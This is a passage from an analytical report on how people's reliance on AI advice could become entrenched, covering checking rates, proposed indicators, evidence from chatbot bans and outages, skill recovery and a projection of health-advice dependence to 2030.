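| Biswas | The habit of not checking | Seeing others accept answers unchecked makes it more attractive | θs > 4 and c between two limits | Rates of checking, but not how far they depend on peers |
| Qiu and colleagues | Beliefs | People and the AI treat each other's beliefs as independent evidence | (N - 1)λ1λ2 > 1 | Variety of concepts in chat logs |
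| Hila | Standards of checking | Delegating pays individually, while others share the cost of errors | T > R > P > S | None |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Shared knowledge | AI replaces the effort that produces general knowledge | ε > 4 for a trap | Activity on Stack Overflow |

No one has estimated the parameters in any of these conditions for a real population of AI users. Surveys give rough estimates of how often people check, and experiments show how often they accept a wrong answer, but neither measures how much a person's checking would change if their friends stopped checking. Biswas presents the model as a way to compare mechanisms rather than as a forecast, and the analysis by Acemoglu and colleagues is purely theoretical.

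The differences between the models matter for policy because a remedy for one kind of lock-in may do nothing for another. Suppose visible checking caught on and everyone began comparing chatbot answers with existing web pages. That would break the habit of unchecked use and, if the pages didn't come from an AI, the feedback between beliefs. But looking up what somebody already knows adds nothing to general knowledge, so the decline that Acemoglu and colleagues describe could continue.

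A gradual loss of checking seems more likely than a sudden collapse. The jumps in Biswas's equation and in the knowledge-collapse model both occur among identical people, whereas real users differ widely in trust, skill and what they stand to lose. Qiu's threshold remains when people differ in trust, but it concerns what they believe, and people could share a false belief while still checking answers on everything else. A jump is most plausible in a small, uniform group whose members face the same incentives and can see one another's work, such as the staff of a newsroom or a hospital department.

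## Which measurements would show entrenchment

If people stop checking AI advice gradually, no single event will mark the point at which their reliance becomes entrenched. Researchers would have to track several measurements for years, chosen to reflect the processes behind entrenchment. They could track adoption by where people take a question first, and weaker checking by how many answers people act on without confirming them. They could track lost skill by how well people work without AI, and lost alternatives by whether people can still find help elsewhere.

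### Eight indicators

Leading indicators change while people can still stop relying on AI fairly easily. Concurrent indicators show that stopping has become hard. Late indicators show this only after an organisation has dismantled its old procedures or a service has failed.

Few of these measurements exist. There are two rough ones for how often people leave AI answers unchecked. One is the share of AI health users in KFF's poll who did not follow up with a provider. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) provides the other. It surveyed 1,500 users in the United States and Britain, and 35.5% said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident. F-Secure sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding worrying results.

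| Timing | Indicator | Who could count it | Reading that points to entrenchment | What else could produce it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | Share of people who ask AI first | Survey bodies | Rises for serious questions as well as minor ones | AI has become the best place to start | Not measured; 1% call AI their main news source |
| Leading | Share of answers people act on unchecked | Survey bodies, AI companies | Rises while AI accuracy stays level or falls | People ask easier questions | 42% of US health users saw no provider afterwards; 35.5% of users rarely or never check confident answers |
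| Leading | How closely people's checking follows their colleagues' | Employers, researchers | People stop checking when they see others stop | Colleagues share the same tasks and deadlines | Not measured |
| Leading | Unaided performance of new cohorts | Schools, professional bodies | Each cohort does worse than the last did at the same age | Changes in teaching or in who takes the test | Not measured for checking advice |
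| Concurrent | Share with no usable alternative | Survey bodies, health services | Rises as services close for lack of users | Shortages older than AI | 6–12% of US adults ask AI about health partly because of cost or access |
| Concurrent | Fall in use after a publicised failure | AI companies, web traffic firms | Use does not fall and checking does not rise | The failure did not concern most users | Not measured |
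| Late | Institutions that have dropped their non-AI procedure | Regulators, auditors | Staff can no longer do the work in time without AI | The old procedure was worse | Not measured |
| Late | Return to normal after an outage | AI companies, researchers | People wait for the AI instead of asking elsewhere | The outage was too short to matter | No routine measure, only studies of single outages and bans |

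The share of AI answers people act on unchecked should not be zero. Biswas gives the example of an AI that is correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10%, on tasks where accepting its answer is the best choice. A user who always accepts still scores 0.15 for overreliance, because some of the answers are wrong or only partly correct. Forecasters should therefore compare the trend in unchecked use with the trend in the AI's accuracy. If both rise together, people may be responding sensibly to a more accurate AI.

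Peer influence is harder to measure, since colleagues may skip checks for the same reason, such as a tight deadline. Biswas suggests an experiment that varies whether people can see if others check. An employer could do this by showing randomly chosen teams how often other teams check AI output.

Test results from new cohorts are a leading indicator of results for the whole adult population decades later. The test could be as simple as asking 18-year-olds to find the mistake in a page of health advice without using AI. It would be most useful if it started soon, because people who turn 18 in 2026 had no chatbot until they were about 14, and it will be too late to test them at 18 once there are later cohorts to compare them with.

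After a publicised failure, researchers need to look at how much people use the AI together with how often they check its answers. People who keep using it but check it more have reacted sensibly, and a count of users would miss that. Use will also recover after an outage whether people cannot do without the service or simply like it, so it is more informative to record whether they found an answer elsewhere, put the question off or guessed during the outage.

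### Slowing down before a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a more general warning sign. As a system approaches a tipping point, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which they call critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes two statistical effects of this slowing. Autocorrelation rises, meaning that each reading more closely resembles the one before it. The readings also vary more widely, because new disturbances arrive before earlier ones have faded.

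A simple formula shows both effects:

y(next) = αy + shock

Here y is the distance of a reading from its usual level, and α is the share of a disturbance that is left one period later. It also equals the autocorrelation. If the shocks have standard deviation d, the variance of the readings is

d² / (1 - α²)

As α approaches 1, the variance grows without limit.

Biswas's simple equation for unchecked use gives values of α. Suppose people decide each month whether to check answers, after seeing how many others accepted answers unchecked the month before. Then α, the response of unchecked use to its own past level, is θs × u(1 - u). The table uses the earlier settings (θ = 10 and s = 0.6), starts with a population in which most people check, and adds monthly shocks with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

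| Advantage of being careful, c | Unchecked use | α | Share of a small disturbance left after three months | Standard deviation of readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4% | 0.21 | 1% | 2.0 points |
| 0.30 | 7% | 0.39 | 6% | 2.2 points |
| 0.26 | 18% | 0.87 | 66% | 4.0 points |

In the last row, the population is just short of its tipping point. More than four-fifths of people still check, but disturbances last far longer and the readings vary twice as widely as in the first row. The formula is only approximate this close to the tipping point. With c at 0.26, unchecked use would keep growing on its own once it passed about 25%, which is less than two standard deviations above its usual level. Chance variation could push it past that level before c fell any further.

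Scheffer and colleagues describe a more direct test, which is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. An AI company could remind randomly chosen users to check sources for a week, then count how many weeks the effect lasted. The result would mean little without also measuring how many people check, because at c = 0.30, α is 0.39 whether 7% or 93% of people accept answers unchecked. Quick recovery shows that the present state is stable, which is desirable only if most people check.

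### Why the warning may not come

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) separates three conditions for a useful warning. The system must have the right kind of transition, the data must be good enough to reveal the slowing, and the signal must distinguish systems about to change from those that are not. Honeybee colonies clearly met only the first condition. In models, colonies slow down before they collapse, but detecting this takes longer and denser records than practical monitoring usually provides. In real hives, the expected temperature trends were detectable but did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived.

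AI advice could fail on all three. If people differ enough for checking to erode smoothly, as in Biswas's full simulation, there is no tipping point. Recovery may still slow somewhat, but at the wrong time. With θs = 3, for instance, α peaks at 0.75, when half the population has already stopped checking.

Some sudden changes also come without slowing beforehand. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) lists chance fluctuations, large shocks and conditions that change faster than the system can follow as causes. AI advice is especially exposed to the last two. A phone maker could give hundreds of millions of people a chatbot in one update, and new models arrive every few months, perhaps before habits have settled around the old ones.

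The data are also sparse. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50 observations in each time window used to estimate variance or autocorrelation. NORC's series on AI use had three waves in 2025. The monthly tracker that Epoch AI began in October 2026 would complete a window of 30 readings in March 2029 and a second window for comparison in September 2031. With 50 readings per window, the second would be complete in January 2035. A yearly survey would need at least 60 years to fill two windows. Climate scientists face the same difficulty. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* estimates that the windows needed to detect its signals are roughly 50 to 75 years long.

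AI companies could produce daily readings, but if a disturbance to people's habits takes three months to fade, a year of daily data covers only about four recoveries.

Even a clear rise in variance could have a cause other than entrenchment. In the example above, the standard deviation would also double if α stayed the same and the shocks became twice as large, perhaps because newspapers had begun to report AI failures more prominently. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend measuring recovery rates directly where possible. They warn that a change of measuring instrument can also create false trends, and Pew made such a change in 2026 when it reworded its chatbot question.

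Early warning indicators have a discouraging record in ecology. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plant and animal plankton in nine lakes with long records. Only four of the 18 plankton groups had gone through what looked like a true critical transition, and most indicators did no better than chance. One version of a machine learning model correctly classified 92% of the monthly series that were heading for a transition but only 20% of those that were not. About 15% of the series in the study were heading for one. At those rates, roughly 17% of the model's alarms would be correct, hardly better than picking series at random.

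Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, found that common early warning indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. They argue that anyone who issues such warnings should report the expected rates of false alarms and missed events. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in a system with many interacting parts, the observed variable may show almost no sign of a tipping point until it is very close, so the absence of a warning is not reassuring either.

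Forecasters will probably learn more from how much people check AI advice than from fluctuations in that level. In the bee study, a fall in average temperature predicted collapse slightly better than the standard warning signals did. In the example above, unchecked use rises from 4% to 18% before the population tips, a change that a survey of 1,000 people would easily detect.

### User counts, stated trust and time spent

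The most widely available figures are poor substitutes for these indicators. User counts vary widely between surveys, even official ones. Son, a reporter for the news site DigitalToday, reports that 38.9% of South Koreans had used generative AI in 2025, up from 24.0% the year before. DigitalToday reports 44.5% for the same year from another official survey, up from about 33%, so the results differ on growth as well as level.

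Even a perfect count of AI users would not show who defers to AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42% of British adults deliberately limit their AI use, but those who use it at all still count as users. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for measuring what people use AI for, and how often, because the same label can cover experiences with very different consequences for health.

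Stated trust has a different flaw, because it partly depends on how much people use AI. In NORC's November 2025 poll, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. If each group had been just as trusting in April, when fewer people used AI, overall trust would still have risen from about 43% to 50% by November.

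People can distrust AI advisors and still depend on them, so low trust doesn't prove independence. F-Secure found that 84% of people who used chatbots at least weekly were concerned about two or more problems with them. Users who check everything would report such concerns, but so would people who have no other source of advice.

Time spent using AI can fall as deference grows. South Koreans who have used generative AI spend an average of 49.6 minutes a day on it, according to Son. That average could fall if people stopped checking answers, because questioning an answer and asking for sources takes longer than accepting it at once. It could also fall if chatbots became faster.

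Researchers' measures need similar care. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments, finds that many of them measure how accurate people's final decisions are, which does not show whether relying on the AI was appropriate in a given case. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a dependency ratio, the quality of the AI's work alone divided by the quality of the work a person and the AI produce together. The paper treats values from 0.8 to 1.0 as a sign that the AI dominates. But if quality means the share of correct answers, an AI that is right 95% of the time will give a ratio of at least 0.95 even if its users check everything, and the ratio would rise as AI improved, however people used it.

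### Who measures reliance now

Several organisations track AI use and opinion, but none appears to track entrenchment. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, asks about AI use, perceived benefits and worries in an annual survey. In the 2025–26 survey, 74% of respondents were concerned that AI might give inaccurate information. The UK AI Security Institute has studied dependence more closely, though mainly emotional dependence. TechWorld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* describes the institute's study of an online community for users of AI companions, some of whom reported "symptoms of withdrawal" when the chatbots went down.

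In the United States, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports results from the National AI Opinion Monitor, which has surveyed the country three times since October 2024. The latest wave, in July 2026, reached 5,154 adults. The researchers concluded that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. That gap is worth measuring regularly. For other countries, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compiles surveys from more than 30, mostly about opinion.

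Among AI companies, Anthropic comes closest to measuring verification, with an *AI fluency index* that records behaviour such as checking facts or asking the chatbot to explain its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*, it covers nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced something finished, such as a document or code. Users gave more detailed instructions in those conversations, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. Like other studies of chat logs, the index doesn't capture any checking that people do outside the chat.

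*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) includes overreliance among the failures developers do not routinely record. It argues that AI systems can both produce errors and weaken people's ability to detect them. If so, a fall in complaints about wrong answers could mean that the AI has improved or that fewer users are checking its answers.

South Korea has the best precedent for an official measure of dependence. DigitalToday's *Teen smartphone overdependence 43 percent highest in five years* describes a yearly government survey that estimates the share of people at risk of phone overdependence. That share fell from 24.2% in 2021 to 22.7% in 2025, but among teenagers it rose to 43.0%, an increase the government attributed partly to generative AI. A similar survey for AI advice would have to ask whether people check the advice and whether they have alternatives to it, because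 being unable to judge an answer is a different problem from a phone habit.

### The smallest useful set

Justified and entrenched reliance look alike while the AI works well. In both cases people use it often, accept most answers and return to it right after an outage. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find out what people would do if circumstances changed, which takes three measurements.

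One measurement is how well people manage without AI. Researchers could pay a random sample to give it up for several weeks and record how often they got a sound answer in time from their own knowledge or another source. This would test both people's skills and the alternatives available to them. Another measurement is how people react when the AI gets worse. In a separate group, researchers could plant errors in answers to harmless questions and compare how often participants rejected wrong and right answers. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, participants rejected wrong answers 20% of the time and right answers 7% of the time. If that gap shrank over the years, people's reliance on the AI would be depending less on the quality of its answers.

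| Do people manage without AI? | Do they react when it gets worse? | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Justified reliance |
| Yes | No | Habit or inattention |
| No | Yes | Unmet need, or alternatives that have disappeared |
| No | No | Entrenchment, if time without AI does not restore what people could do before |

The remaining measurement, which checks the condition in the last row, is a repeat of the unaided test at the end of the weeks without AI. If people's scores improve towards those of similar people in earlier years, their reliance is reversible.

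The main weakness of this design is that the most dependent people may refuse to take part. Researchers would have to report how many refused and how much money the others wanted, although a high price may only show that people find AI useful. They also could not ethically plant errors in advice about chest pain, so for the most serious questions they would have to infer people's reactions from real failures. To detect a change of five percentage points in a share near one half, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each year compared.

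## Whether entrenched reliance can be reversed

Taking AI away from people for several weeks would show how far they can undo their reliance on it, and some people have already gone without it. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, AI services often fail for hours at a time, and researchers have paid regular users to stop. There are longer records for older technologies, because navies, airlines and governments have tried to bring back skills and equipment they had given up. How hard it is to reverse reliance depends on what has to be restored, which may be a person's habit or skill, an institution's procedure, or a society's infrastructure.

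### Habits during a trial, a ban or an outage

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half had to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Of the two-week participants who completed the final survey, 81% complied fully.

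The two-week group did not spend significantly more time working than the one-day group. They met more people in person and became slightly less lonely. About 8% of their written answers described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI. This suggests a fairly easy return to older habits. But Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much people got done or whether the answers they found were right. They also enrolled only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably missed the most dependent users.

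It is unclear whether the break changed anyone's habits for long. Two weeks later, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. The ChatGPT usage data that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. Those data are too imprecise to rule out a real reduction, but they are a reason for caution about self-reported reductions.

Heavy users can find even a short break difficult. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly in their twenties, to go four working days without chatbots. They went back to search engines, which now seemed laborious, and some asked other people for help but worried about being a nuisance. They accepted lower-quality writing and put off some tasks until the study ended. One said she would not have joined in a week when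 she had a coding assignment, because she had never written code without ChatGPT.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT began on 1 April 2023, with almost no warning, and many Italians looked for a way around it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the first working week.

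That paper is also the source of a widely quoted claim that the ban halved Italian programmers' output for two days. It examined about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The chance that a user affiliated with an organisation published a finished version of a program fell by 50%, but broader measures of output did not change significantly. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which has since replaced the paper, studied more than 36,000 users and found no overall effect on output in the first four working days of the ban. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two of those days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code.

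Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks in *Beyond Code* and reached a different conclusion. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries during Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15% and was still about 8% below its old level in the four weeks after the ban, although this gap is only weakly significant.

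Bonabi and colleagues argue that a window of a few days is too short to show the full effect. But they found an 8.7% drop in the first week alone, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found none in that week, so the length of the window can't fully explain why the results differ. The two teams also used different measures of output and different comparison countries.

Even the larger estimates show a modest loss, and the people affected had had access to ChatGPT for only four months. Few rival chatbots were available in Italy at the time, and Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that programmers moved to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant. A ban on one company's chatbot today would probably send most of its users to another. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that the ban also affected financial analysts, who made less accurate forecasts and relied more on industry-specific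 information.

Outages are far more common than bans but much shorter. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, counted 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and one day at 17 AI companies from January 2025 to October 2026. They averaged less than four hours. Wu also studied people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing a new program fell to about two-thirds of normal. It was just as low two days later and rebounded on the third day, which suggests that many programmers waited for the AI to return.

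Investors may trade less when ChatGPT is unavailable. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied American share trading during ChatGPT outages. *Generative AI and the stock market*, by Chong, reports that trading volume was about 10% lower during eight outages in 2023, averaging two hours each. The drop began about half an hour into an outage, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to interpret news rather than to place orders. Market data can't show whether they made the missing trades later.

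The US government forced a longer withdrawal on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It began restoring access on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

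The episode shows that a government can remove a leading model overnight, but it is a weak test of dependence. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company had released Fable 5 widely only that week and had tightly limited access to Mythos. Most customers therefore had no time to build habits around either model, and they could use an older model or a competitor's instead. No study appears to have measured what customers did while the models were offline, and nobody has yet removed all AI advice from a whole population.

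How people respond to losing access to AI seems to depend on how long they expect to go without it. Many wait if they expect to lose it for only a few hours. If they expect to lose it for several days, they go back to search engines and other people, and lower their standards for some tasks. When a ban has no announced end, some look for a way around it.

### Giving up by choice

Young Americans are using chatbots more, even though many are wary of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, a larger share than in any older group. Yet 66% of this age group used chatbots, up from 55% in 2024, and 31% used one daily.

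Wariness may still have slowed the growth. Between 2024 and 2026, use rose by 0.46 among adults under 30 and by about 0.8 in each of the three older groups, measured on the logistic scale with a ceiling of 100%. But the same slowdown would appear if young adults were approaching a ceiling below 100% for a reason other than wariness. Pew's change of question could also have affected age groups differently.

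Earlier scandals changed what people searched for more than whether they searched. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from internet companies. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms then fell by a few percent, and Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by a fifth or more. Neither result suggests that people stopped searching. The 2014 dip in online health searching was temporary, and no evidence links it to Snowden's revelations.

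In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. That year 42% of adult users told Pew they had taken a break from Facebook of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phone. Yet the share of American adults using Facebook was 68% in 2018 and 69% in 2019, so many people can take a break from a service without its reach declining.

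Stopping may be hardest for people who are emotionally attached to a chatbot. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes posts by teenagers who used Character.AI, which offers chatbots with personalities, largely for company. They felt sad, anxious or incomplete when they tried to quit. Someone who only asks a chatbot for advice, such as how to fill in a tax form, is less likely to feel this way, but someone who also uses it for company might.

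### Which skills come back

People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by memorising lists of syllables, forgetting them and then learning them again in less time.

Some skills survive long disuse. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking its position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A 1998 meta-analysis led by Winfred Arthur likewise found that cognitive skills fade more than physical ones. Judging whether advice is sound is a cognitive skill, so it may fade more than a pilot's ability to control an aircraft.

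The limited evidence on AI is mixed. The experienced Norwegian doctors who stopped using AI in colonoscopies showed no clear loss of skill. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages, which suggests they had learned from it.

A study of logic puzzles was less encouraging. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who put in more effort of their own improved more. Because people chose whether to ask, differences in motivation could explain part of this. The researchers also varied the cost of asking, and people asked more often when it was lower. A small charge or delay might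 therefore preserve some independent practice without a ban on AI help.

How long recovery takes is unknown. Liu and colleagues did not retest people after the session, and no study appears to have measured how long people take to regain a skill they lost through using AI. People who never had the skill, such as the Korean participant who had only ever coded with ChatGPT, would need the full original training. That participant told the researchers that she had little desire to learn.

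### Restoring an institution's procedure

The US Naval Academy stopped requiring midshipmen to learn celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) in the late 1990s, when GPS seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack electronic navigation. The new teaching took about three hours per midshipman, or about 3,300 hours a year for a year group of roughly 1,100, which is a small amount of time for the academy. But three hours cover only the basics, and no published test appears to have measured how accurately the graduates can find their position at sea.

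The academy could do this cheaply because the officers who navigate merchant ships had kept the skill. International rules require them to learn celestial navigation, so instructors, textbooks and sextants were still available.

Aviation regulators have tried to prevent pilots from losing their manual flying skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Since March 2019, airline training has also had to include hand-flown manoeuvres such as slow flight and recovery from a stall. But in 2016 the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, so it could not easily tell whether airlines were following its 2013 advice.

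Schools and universities can bring back AI-free work within a term. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of the blue booklets American students use for handwritten exams had risen by more than 30% in a year at Texas A&M University and by 80% in two years at the University of California, Berkeley. Sweden has made a broader shift back to paper, though because of worries about screens rather than AI. It set aside 685 million kronor for printed schoolbooks in 2023 and 500 million for each of the next two years, or about 1,500 kronor per pupil in compulsory school over the three years.

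Neither change has yet produced clear evidence of better skills. A handwritten exam shows what students can do alone, but improves their skill only if it makes them practise. Changing the AI may work as well as removing it. In the 2025 school trial by Bastani and colleagues, students who had used a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam without AI as students who had never had a chatbot. Medical schools could also have students work on some cases without AI, though nobody seems to have compared this with training that uses AI throughout.

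Banning AI can have side effects for an institution that depends on volunteers. Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022. *Unraveling the Impact* reports that users then posted fewer questions and answers, and that there seem to have been fewer first-time contributors. ChatGPT had been released less than a week before the ban, and its release alone could have drawn people away. The paper also tests its explanation against Italy's ban and an experiment with 440 participants, which makes it less likely that the release explains the whole decline.

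### Rebuilding infrastructure

Satellite navigation shows how hard it is to rebuild an alternative once its equipment is gone. GPS signals are faint, so a jammer can drown them out over a wide area. Loran, an older system of powerful radio transmitters on the ground, is much harder to jam, but the US Coast Guard switched off its Loran transmitters in 2010. In 2018 Congress ordered a ground-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if money was available, but the country still did not have one by 2025.

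Britain had eLoran, a modern version of the Loran radio navigation system, working along its east coast in 2014. A receiver needs signals from at least three transmitters to find its position, and Britain relied on its neighbours for some of them. When they switched theirs off at the end of 2015, British ships lost the service. A decade later, the British government committed about £70 million to bring eLoran back.

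Keeping part of an old system is easier than rebuilding it. The FAA once had 896 ground-based radio beacons for aircraft (VORs) and plans to keep about 590 of them. It chose that number so that a pilot who loses GPS anywhere over the mainland United States can use the beacons to reach an airport within 100 nautical miles.

For AI advice, the comparable infrastructure is mainly other people and the places where one can reach them, and some of it is intact. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examines Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly. It estimates that their monthly posts rose by 5% relative to other communities, with a margin of error that rules out a fall of more than about 3%. Not every forum, therefore, had a drop like Stack Overflow's 25%. Someone who gives up AI can still ask strangers on Reddit, but reopening a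 clinic's telephone line would require money, trained staff and callers who remember the service.

### Is reversal impossible, or do people simply relearn?

| What has to recover | How long it took | What it needed | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit | Changed within days of losing AI, but use largely resumed when AI returned | Blocked access or payment | No case lasted longer than about four weeks |
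| A skill | Unknown for skills lost through AI | Practice, and teachers who still have the skill | Nobody has timed recovery |
| A procedure | Three hours of teaching, after a gap of about 17 years, for the basics of celestial navigation | A decision to restore it, and people elsewhere who had kept the method | Few institutions measured the results |
| Infrastructure | Still missing in the United States 15 years after Loran closed | Money and, in Britain's case, neighbours' cooperation | No comparable case for AI advice |

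None of these cases shows that reversal is impossible, and none matches the mathematical model's prediction that recovery from a decade of delegation would take centuries. American and British engineers still know how to build a ground-based navigation system, and the delays have been mainly about money and priorities.

It is too optimistic to expect a whole population to simply relearn lost skills. A navy can order its officers to practise, and an airline can pay its pilots to spend a day in a simulator, but nobody can require this of everyone who asks a chatbot about money or a rash. Each person would have to choose the slower method while the faster one was still available, and few people seem to do this for long.

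Recovery also depends on how many people still have the skill and how long it takes to teach. Suppose everyone who has it teaches m others at a time, each course lasts L years, and the new learners then become teachers too. If a share s of the people who need the skill still has it, the time until they all have it is about

T = L × ln(1/s) / ln(1 + m)

A simple skill, such as comparing two sources of health advice, might take a month to learn, and each person who has it might teach 10 others in that time. Even if only 1% of people still had the skill, the rest could learn it in about two months if they wanted to. In a profession where each expert trains one new expert every five years, recovery would take about 17 years if 10% of members still had the skill, and about 33 years if only 1% did.

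## Putting a date on entrenchment

If a profession could need decades to regain a lost skill, it would help to know in advance when reliance on AI is likely to become hard to undo. Existing forecasts estimate how many people will use AI or how much influence it will have, but not how many will be unable to do without it. A rough calculation for health advice shows what a forecaster would need to know.

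### A calculation for health advice

For a given kind of question, the share of a population that depends on AI advisors is

D = A × U × N

A is the share of people who ask an AI. U is the share of those people who act on its answer without checking it. Among people who do both, N is the share who have no ready alternative, such as a doctor, a pharmacist or a well-informed relative. The formula is an illustration and doesn't come from a published study.

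In KFF's March poll, 29% of American adults had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, which gives A. Of those users, 42% did not follow up with a provider, which serves as a stand-in for U. Multiplying the two gives 12% of adults. Nobody has measured N, but it can't be more than 1, so at most about 12% relied on AI alone. The true share is probably well below that, because some of the 42% will have ignored the answer, checked it on a website or asked about something too minor for a doctor.

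The 12% is an upper bound only for people who told KFF they had used AI, so it may leave out people who read AI summaries. It also counts people as checking if they followed up at all, even if they asked AI ten questions and raised only one with a doctor.

A survey from late 2025 comes closer to measuring what people did because of the advice. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report that 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information skipped a visit to a provider within 30 days because of it. They project this to 14 million adults, or about 5% of the adult population. But they also report that only 25% of adults had ever used AI for health information, and 14% of that group would be about 9 million. The larger number may include people who saw AI answers only in web searches. Either way, these people deferred to AI when they could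 have seen a provider.

The best available evidence about N is why people turned to AI. In KFF's poll, between 19% and 37% of AI health users gave cost or poor access to care as a major reason, depending on how many gave both reasons. If those problems were equally common among people who didn't follow up, D would be between 2% and 5%. If everybody with one of these problems had failed to follow up, D could be as high as 11%. D could also be below 2%, since someone who can't afford a doctor may still have a pharmacist nearby.

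### Projecting it to 2030

The projection needs a ceiling for A. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% of adults used chatbots for health in June 2026, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% used chatbots at all in February. Roughly seven in ten chatbot users therefore ask about health. If that ratio holds and overall chatbot use stops at 65%, the bottom of the range suggested earlier, health use will stop at about 45%. A high ceiling of 80% seems reasonable because that share of people in Cyprus look up physical health information online.

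KFF has measured yearly use only once, so the growth rate has to come from monthly use, which rose from 17% to 29% in just under two years. On a logistic curve, A would then reach 43% by March 2030 with the low ceiling and 58% with the high one.

U could stay at 42% or rise to 58%, which is already the figure for users under 30. A rise is plausible because people are becoming more confident that they can judge information from chatbots. In June 2024, KFF found that 56% of adults were not confident they could tell whether such information was true. By May 2026, that share had fallen to 44%.

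| Ceiling for AI health use | Users who don't follow up | Adults who ask AI and don't follow up | Dependent adults if half of these have no alternative | Dependent adults if a fifth have none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, for comparison | 42% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| 45% | 42% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 45% | 58% | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| 80% | 42% | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| 80% | 58% | 34% | 17% | 7% |

Moving N from a fifth to a half multiplies the result by 2.5, while moving either the ceiling or the rate of checking from its low to its high value raises it by just under 40%. N has the largest effect partly because its range is so wide, and the range is wide because nobody has surveyed people about alternatives. Adding one survey question about them would therefore improve the forecast more than another year of adoption data.

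The same uncertainty makes any single date unreliable. Suppose we call a population dependent once D reaches 10%. If N is a half and people check as often as they do now, the high-ceiling curve reaches 10% in the second half of 2028 and the low-ceiling curve never does. If N is a fifth, no combination in the table ever reaches it. Reaching 10% would meet only the first part of the test for entrenchment, which is that people could not easily do without the advisor.

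### What forecasters expect

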